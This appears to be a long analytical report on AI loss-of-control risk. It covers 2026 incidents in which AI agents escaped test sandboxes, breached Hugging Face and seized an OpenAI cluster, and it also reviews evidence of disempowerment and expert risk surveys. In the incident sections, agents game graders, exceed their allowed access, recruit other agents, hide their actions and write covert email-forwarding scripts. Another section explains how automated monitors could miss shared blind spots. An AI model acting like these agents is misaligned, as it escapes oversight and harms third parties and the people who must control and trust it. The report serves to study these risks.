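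OpenAI found the source of the Hugging Face attack by accident. On 19 July an alarm alerted staff to agents moving through the company's research infrastructure, where the agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. Some of them were copies of a different model, which had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents. Staff began to shut down the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. While investigating, they found the stolen Hugging Face keys, and on 20 July they realised that the attacker had been their own system, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 12 days after they had got back onto the internet.

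OpenAI rebuilt the cluster, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had driven the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint alleges 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and two weeks of repair work by the platform's security team. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

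The evidence is best for the week from 7 to 13 July. For the months before and the days after, outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, barred questions about its safeguards and its response, and could redact anything not yet public. The investigators had six days on site and far too many transcripts to read, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

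### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all of which happened during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes them, along with a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. The table lists them with the July events.

| Case | Intended task | Limit exceeded | Detection or disclosure | Harm | Control regained? |
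|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hacking exercises in a sandbox | Broke into another company | Hugging Face shut them out after two days; OpenAI made the link after nine | Private data and code taken; two weeks of repairs alleged | Yes |
| OpenAI agents in its own research systems | Hacking exercises in a sandbox | Took administrator control of a cluster | Alarm on 19 July; related tampering began on 9 July | Cluster rebuilt; no effect on customer data | Yes, after the rebuild |
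| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Security test | Entered a third party's system | Disclosed July–September | Read a user's personal information | Yes, as far as is known |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attack on a fictional company | Attacked a real business with a similar name | Disclosed July–September | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Yes, as far as is known |
| Anthropic research model | Security test | Broke into unrelated accounts | Disclosed July–September | Accounts compromised | The agent backed off |
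| Claude Mythos 5 | Security test | Published a malicious software package | Disclosed July–September | Real systems installed it | Yes, as far as is known |
| OpenAI agent with email scripts | Not stated | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient | Disclosed within weeks, on 18 November | None; it never ran them | Not in doubt |

The faults in these cases vary. Opus 4.7 seems to have mistaken a real company for its fictional target. The early version of Opus 4.6 continued after its attempts to abort failed, which suggests that the test gave it no workable way to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, recorded in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI is uncertain but thinks the email scripts might be a side effect of safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

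The list is also incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the admissions following the Hugging Face breach included the hacking of an Australian government website. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents got into a foreign government's health databases, and that another agent escaped during training on 20 September. The problem also predates the summer of 2026. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside computers.

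### How far along the chain these cases go

The July agents clearly reached step 2, escape from human direction. For days they pursued aims that nobody had given them and went places they had not been sent, and the company running them did not know. They only partly reached step 3. OpenAI's first attempt to regain control, on 5 and 6 July, failed within about two days. The second attempt succeeded 22 days after the alarm that staff had decided not to act on.

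Containment succeeded partly because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them as soon as it knew. The agents also put up little resistance at Hugging Face. When their access keys stopped working on 13 July, one agent decided to wait until they worked again, and another told the board that this line of attack no longer worked. But the main coordinators had already stopped running by then, and nobody knows how they would have responded to the lockout.

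None of the cases reached step 4, and all were recoverable loss-of-control incidents. The victims lost data, privacy and working time, but kept all their power to decide what happened next. OpenAI took weeks to understand the threat, then began shutting down the tests within hours of the alarm on 19 July. A future incident that took as long to notice, but involved faster or better hidden agents, could be much harder to reverse.

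### A takeover attempt in miniature, or bad security?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is well known for his warnings about advanced AI, told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." He said they had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. He described agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

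That account makes the events sound more like a single campaign than they were. OpenAI says the activity in its own systems played no part in the breach of Hugging Face, and some of it came from a different model. But Russell is right about July under the definition of loss of control that a United Nations scientific panel gave in September. Hindustan Times also reports that definition, which is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

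Paul Christiano's comparison with the early stages of a takeover fits the evidence better than one might expect. The agents tried to control the grading, gathered access and computing power, recruited others and experimented with hiding what they had done. OpenAI's review of the research model's training also supports his account of the motive. OpenAI found cases where the model was rewarded for cheating or for breaking through the limits of its environment, and both behaviors became more common as training went on.

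The comparison fails on motive, because the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. The agent that had assigned the most work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into, and seemed to lose interest once others found no connection. An agent seeking power for its own sake, or as protection against people, would have had strong reason to keep such valuable access. Wijk and colleagues did not have permission to study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so we can't tell from their report how far the behaviour might have gone.

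Many security specialists, including Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, read the incidents as ordinary security failures and misconfigured tests. In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the warnings that staff missed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the platform's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

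Much of the record supports them. OpenAI had switched off the filters that its public products use to block cyberattacks, given many agents the same login, set tasks that nobody could solve and let a test continue after an alarm. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. If that result holds up, the July agents' behavior is weak evidence of how the company's products behave with ordinary customers.

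But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why over 90% of one group joined an attack they recognised as wrong. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on its findings. In the international report's terms, weak security gave the agents an opportunity, and training had given them the propensity to use it. A company that fixed only its security would have to find every flaw before its agents did, and in July the agents found several that nobody had known about.

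If bad security was the main cause, such incidents should become rare as companies isolate their tests properly, even as models grow more capable. If the main cause was the models' aims, agents should keep finding new ways out. The escape alleged for 20 September, two months after OpenAI had started to rebuild its defences, is weak evidence for the second explanation, because it is one event at one company and the repairs were still under way.

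### Why incident counts are poor trend data

Yearly counts from the AI Incident Database are a poor test of those predictions. The database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, but almost none of that 55% increase can be read as a trend in loss of control. The database covers harms and near misses of every kind in which AI played a part, including deepfake fraud and self-driving car crashes. It also depends on people submitting reports, mostly press articles, which editors then group into incidents. Each incident counts once regardless of its size, so one fake video can add as much to the total as a breach by 700 agents.

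The AI incidents monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more automated. Its software scans news from around the world and groups the stories into events. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but didn't. This method requires no volunteers, but its count depends on what journalists choose to cover. Neither method could have picked up the agents' message board in May, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it then.

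The number of incidents that a database records can be written as

N = E × r × s

where E is the number of times people use an AI system, r is the share of those uses that lead to an incident, and s is the share of incidents that somebody notices and reports. A trend in danger would be a trend in r, or in the severity of each incident. If AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and reporting stayed the same, the 55% rise would mean that the rate per use had fallen by 22%.

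The way incidents are reported has changed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated "critical" and had taken months to discover and disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a spike in the autumn, although some of them happened in earlier months.

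California's complaint suggests how large this effect could be. It says that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in tests and had made only 27 of those cases public. If both figures are right, a law requiring full disclosure would roughly triple the public count, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Definitions differ just as much. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results or went against what users wanted. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that tracks reports of loss of control, counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total. That is almost as many as the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025 across every kind of harm.

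The centre called its August figure a record, above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are about 339 for August and 315 for March, a difference of 24. Even if incidents were independent of one another, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 26 between two such months, so this one is no evidence of a rise. The August window also includes the weeks when the Hugging Face breach was in the news and people had more reason to look for and report similar cases.

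Counts are still useful because they give a minimum number of incidents of each kind. To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how many agents were running, for how long and with what permissions. AISI could calculate one for its July tests because it knew there had been 122 runs. For the Hugging Face breach, the best documented incident so far, the public knows only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, because the company redacted some of the numbers from the investigators' report.

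## Data on whether people are handing decisions to AI

Gradual disempowerment might never cause an incident that anyone would report, so its first signs should appear in ordinary data about who has a job, who makes decisions, what shapes people's beliefs, and how well people could manage without AI. All of these signs also have innocent explanations, because people routinely delegate to machines without losing control of them.

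### Does the economy still need people's work?

Kulveit and colleagues think firms' need for human labour is one of the protections that AI could remove. Payroll records give the most detailed picture of whether that need is shrinking. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

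Job losses were not widespread in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and it rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment of young workers in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as that of young workers in the other occupations, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been. That gap was 15% in July 2025. It grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and the declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

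AI may not have caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they also found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that exposed occupations were already following a somewhat different trend before generative AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points to other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Those effects began in 2022, which makes ChatGPT a less likely cause because it was not released until the end of November that year.

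Some studies find little or no effect on jobs. Infobae's account of the 2026 AI100 report mentions a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours, and an Anthropic study that found no extra unemployment in exposed occupations. The Anthropic study did find slower hiring of young people, which fits the ADP data. Slower hiring in one age group can easily leave total unemployment unchanged, particularly if some of those affected stay in education or take other jobs.

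Data on how many firms use AI are a limited measure of how much they depend on it. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. The survey counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm whose agents do all its purchasing. Figures for agents are much lower, still in single digits in nearly every business department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. The index itself, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while almost half expected little or no change.

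The economy still needs people. The gap among young workers could matter more later, because today's junior staff are the people who in 20 years would know how to do the work without AI.

### Who decides in an AI company?

Anthropic publishes an unusually direct measure of how much work one organisation delegates to AI. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large portions of a task under close direction) or above, and none of it had reached AL5.

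Anthropic produced these ratings by having its own models examine Slack messages and other work records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised the company's earlier reliance on staff surveys because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Using work records avoids that problem, but a model reading them may also misjudge who did what. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so someone outside the company may eventually be able to check the ratings.

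Even if the figures are accurate, AI's share could rise without anyone giving up a decision. If staff led 100 projects in February and the same 100 in August, while agents led another 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run, AI's share in August would be 35 out of 135, or 26%. The scale also rises in steps, so if much of the work was already near the top of AL3, a small improvement in the models could move a lot of it into AL4 at once. Counts of the decisions that staff still make, by type, would show more reliably than shares whether people are handing decisions to AI.

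The figures on supervision are more troubling. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it happened. It reviewed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. By then, agents were making over 200 million decisions a week. Automatic checking is not sinister in itself, and banks use it for most card payments, leaving only a few to staff. But a bank's fraud filter is very different from the customers it checks, while the monitors and the agents are both AI models. If they share a blind spot, the cases that people most need to see may not be among the 50.

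The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. This suggests that people are still reading the code, since a review that had become a formality would not cause delays. If the bottleneck disappeared, researchers would need to find out whether reviewers had better tools or had stopped reading the code.

Delegation among Anthropic's customers has not moved in only one direction. The company's Economic Index separates uses of Claude into automation (handing over a task) and collaboration (working on it with the model). In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automation, compared with about half on the Claude.ai website. By the January 2026 edition, collaboration had risen to just over half of chats on the website. A steady slide into dependence would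 not produce that change, although one would expect such a slide to begin in business software.

Delegation can also change decisions when people remain formally in charge. According to Infobae, an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 let participants delegate a task to an AI by giving it only a general goal, such as making more money. The share who acted honestly fell from 95% to 12%. Participants could still ask for honest results, but a vague goal let them profit from cheating without asking for it.

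### Who decides in war?

According to Infobae, the 2026 AI100 report claims that lethal attacks in active conflicts have already happened without a person taking part in the decision. Public evidence supports a narrower claim. Army Technology quotes the New York Times on new Ukrainian drones that, once locked on a target, can chase and strike it "with no further human involvement". This takes the pilot out of the final approach, but it does not mean the drone chose the target. Heat-seeking missiles have followed targets by themselves since the 1950s. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. This is closer to the AI100 claim, but the panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

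In larger targeting systems, a person makes the final decision. In the US military's Maven Smart System, software identifies possible targets and ranks ways to attack them, and an officer reviews the recommendations before authorising a strike, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. The officer's decision covers only the options the software has put forward. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the degree of automation differs between tasks, which include spotting objects, comparing courses of action and estimating collateral damage.

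An officer's final say over a target is a weaker check when the officer has little time to review it. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong*, Israeli analysts working on Gaza could propose up to 100 targets a day, reportedly with AI's help, up from about 50 a year. One officer reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them. Both could be right, since a person can make every final decision and still nearly always accept the AI's recommendation.

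Arab News recalls that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided a computer warning of five American missiles was false, because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. He later said that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on.

There is no usable trend data for any of this. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the US Department of War, when pressed about strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If the armed forces cannot tell afterwards whether AI took part in a strike, nobody can count the strikes in which AI made the decision. The AI100 panel may be right that such decisions have happened, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are becoming more common.

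### Who shapes people's beliefs?

*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. An automated system rated whether each conversation could distort the user's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. A case is severe if the AI's influence is extensive enough to fundamentally compromise the user's judgement.

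About one conversation in 1,300 showed the potential for severe distortion of reality, and evidence that such harm had actually happened was rarer still. About one in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, which was associated with more disempowerment. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 with the potential for severe distortion of reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

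The overall rate of severe reality distortion potential depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk. If it carried none, the rate in the remaining conversations would be about one in 790. Anthropic could therefore lower the overall rate by attracting more programmers, and the rate would rise if more people asked for advice about their marriages, even if Claude treated every user as before.

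The study found that disempowerment potential rose over time and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The rise could reflect a change in who uses Claude or what they talk about. The system also analyzed only the text, so it could not detect whether a user later checked Claude's claims with a friend. People have always taken bad advice from relatives and newspapers too, and nobody has a comparable rate for those sources.

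Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly. In one published in *Science* in 2026 and described by Infobae, talking to an AI designed to agree with its users made them less willing to resolve conflicts and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred its answers, so companies that train models on what users like could unintentionally make those models agree with users more.

AISI and researchers at Oxford tested deliberate persuasion in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than persuasion tournament winners or world championship debaters did, even when these experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers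 at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Changing one's mind after hearing more information is often sensible, so these results do not by themselves show manipulation. The text format also put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because they could not use their faces or voices. But most people talk to chatbots through text, and an AI would also be able to write faster and at greater length than people outside the laboratory.

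These experiments measure what AI can do when someone uses it to persuade, but not how much of what people now believe came from AI, or whose interests it served. To measure that, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and record where they learned things. Chat logs from a single company cannot replace such a study.

### Could people take the work back?

Few studies test what happens when people have to work without AI again. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, is among the most direct. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence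 interval roughly 1.5 to 10.5). The study did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a change in the kind of patients could explain part of the drop.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students had never mastered the material, so this is a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, but over a generation either would leave a profession in much the same position.

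There are even fewer documented cases of organisations that tried to withdraw an AI system and could not. The nearest examples involve older software. The UK Post Office has tried several times to replace Horizon, an accounting system whose faults contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of branch managers. It was still using Horizon in 2025, 25 years after introducing it. Reversal can also be quick. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, and a year later it was recruiting people for that work again. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

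Taking back decisions that belong to a whole society would require political effort as well as skill. Infobae mentions an experiment, cited in the AI100 report, in which people who were told that AI replaces jobs participated less in politics. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of link between economic and political influence, but one experiment cannot show that it happens on a large scale.

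### Telling disempowerment from ordinary delegation

Most of these figures would rise in a world heading for disempowerment, but also in one where people delegate happily and can stop whenever they like. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that we are heading for disempowerment. They expect AI to lead half of AI research by some date with 90% probability if we are, and 80% if we are in the harmless world. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises their 20% only to about 22%.

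A test of reversibility could be much more informative. If important organisations would fail a trial withdrawal of their AI with 70% probability in the first world and 10% in the second, a failure would raise the probability of being in the first world from the same 20% to about 64%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a dramatic trend can be weak evidence if it would occur in both worlds.

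Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A falling labour share would indicate what they call relative disempowerment, which a count of jobs could miss. Metrics proposed for monitoring automated AI research are meant to be read together. For example, more use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be worrying if defects in its work were also rising, but less so if they were falling.

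A company could hand over more decisions to AI, see fewer defects and still become unable to take those decisions back. Records of how often people overrule AI are also hard to interpret, because an officer who rejects one recommendation in a thousand may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped checking. Airports test whether screeners are checking by having software insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Hospitals, banks and armed forces could similarly insert known errors into AI recommendations during exercises, and record how many their staff catch and how quickly.

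The colonoscopy study is the best model so far for measuring reversibility, because it compared how well the same centres worked without AI before and after they started using it. An organisation could do the same by switching off an AI system for a day and measuring how much work its staff complete and how many mistakes they make. The first trial would mostly test whether experienced staff still remember the job, so the organisation would have to repeat it as those staff retire.

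## Surveys and forecasts of loss of control

Payroll data and trial withdrawals can show how much people depend on today's AI, but not whether people would regain control of much more capable systems or how they would live if they didn't. To study those questions, researchers have mostly had to ask experts what they expect, and the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

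### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid those who took part, and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 people replied, or about 15%.

Each respondent to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) received one of three questions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. The table gives the results.

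| Version | Cause and time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the general question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median gives a typical researcher's answer, but someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, which is three times the median.

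The control question is the only one that names loss of control, and its median answer was twice as high as the general question's. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is just one way that AI could cause such a catastrophe. People could also misuse it, so the probability on the control question should be no higher than on the general one. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that people had already lost control and estimated only what would follow. Someone who gave loss of control a 30% chance, and catastrophe after it a one-in-three chance, would answer 10% if they read the question as intended and 33% if they assumed control was already lost.

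These figures cover outcomes in which people survive but lose power, as well as extinction, so none of them is a probability of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some mentioned other outcomes in their comments. Two researchers could both answer 5% when one is thinking of extinction and the other of people living on without power.

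With a 15% response rate, the results could be biased if worried researchers were keener to reply. AI Impacts has some good evidence against a large bias. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply but gave higher medians, which would bias the result downwards. These checks make it unlikely that safety campaigners produced the figure, though the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

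### Did the median really double?

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives the median as 10%.

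The doubling of the median overstates how much the answers changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents move past the midpoint. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents had already given 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The mean is less prone to such jumps, and it rose by only 2.1 percentage points. If about half the respondents received the general question, as in 2023, and their answers varied as much as they did then, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

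The mix of respondents may also have changed. The response rate fell to 10%, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The survey therefore suggests a modest rise in concern by the end of 2024. It can't show how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026, because AI Impacts collected the answers 21 months before publishing them.

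Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend even more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks. A forecast of loss of control that relies on one of these dates would therefore change greatly if it used the other.

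### Experts against superforecasters

Conference authors know AI, but few of them practise forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to predict rare and distant events, therefore ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants made their own forecasts, argued in teams and then revised their numbers, with rewards for persuasive reasoning.

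In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Individual answers varied far more than the medians, and among experts and superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure as about 3%, but that is only the experts' median.

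These numbers can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%. The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. If eight billion people lived permanently under machines they could not correct, that would count as severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' question, but not as any kind of catastrophe in the tournament, which required mass death. A forecaster could therefore think dystopia quite likely and still give a low probability in the tournament without being inconsistent.

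The tournament also produced the largest framing effect recorded in this field. FRI gave one group examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for extinction risks in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when people gave percentages. Lowering 5% by six orders of magnitude would make it one in 20 million.

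Some people who write 1% may well mean something much smaller. But it is hard to explain answers of 10% or 50% that way. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who have not. The lightning example could also have lowered the answers. Nobody can tell which format gives the more accurate probability, because there is no record of similar events to check against.

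### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In 2023 FRI brought together 22 people with opposing views of the risk for a study, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for evidence that would change their minds. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group moved far towards the other.

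The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms (extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing). The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics expected society to change slowly and people to resist dangerous systems, which leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2100. However, FRI changed both the period and the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from counting very low wellbeing as well as death.

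The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and the other group would be somewhat reassured if there were none by 2030. AISI's replication tests address a similar question but don't settle it, because the best models passed many of the separate tasks but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

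Resolving even a very good crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A sceptic whose risk estimate rose tenfold would still be at only 1.2%. The groups disagreed less about what evidence would appear by 2030 than about how the world would respond to powerful AI over the following decades, so a capability test can't settle the dispute. Records of how quickly institutions notice failures and regain control of systems would be more relevant.

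### Following the same forecasters over time

When a survey is repeated with new respondents, researchers can't tell whether opinions changed or different people answered. To address this, FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same pool of people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and FRI also surveys superforecasters and the general public. Most questions concern events within a few years, such as how many working hours AI will assist, so FRI can score many of the forecasts while the panel is still running.

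*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round of forecasts in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace in METR's original 2025 paper. A more recent estimate, for tasks completed with 50% success, is a doubling every 3.6 months. If progress at 80% success were equally fast, the figure would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

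METR added a record-setting model to its chart on 8 May, while FRI's round was still open, so some respondents may have seen important evidence that others had not. METR has since added longer tasks, and FRI will need to decide which version of the measure to use to resolve the question. A panel meant to run for decades would face this problem repeatedly, as AI becomes too capable for each successive test.

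LEAP also shows how easily a careful survey can be misread. No objective measure will settle whether AI progress by 2030 was "rapid", so FRI asked experts what share of the panel would later choose that description. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader, titotal, objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the EA Forum. An average of 23% could mean a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", or near-certainty that about a quarter of its members will.

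The median forecast of such a panel can hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from LEAP's 2025 forecasts on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If later answers converged, FRI could check whether the same people had changed their minds, which a survey with new respondents could not do.

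### How far can anyone trust these forecasts?

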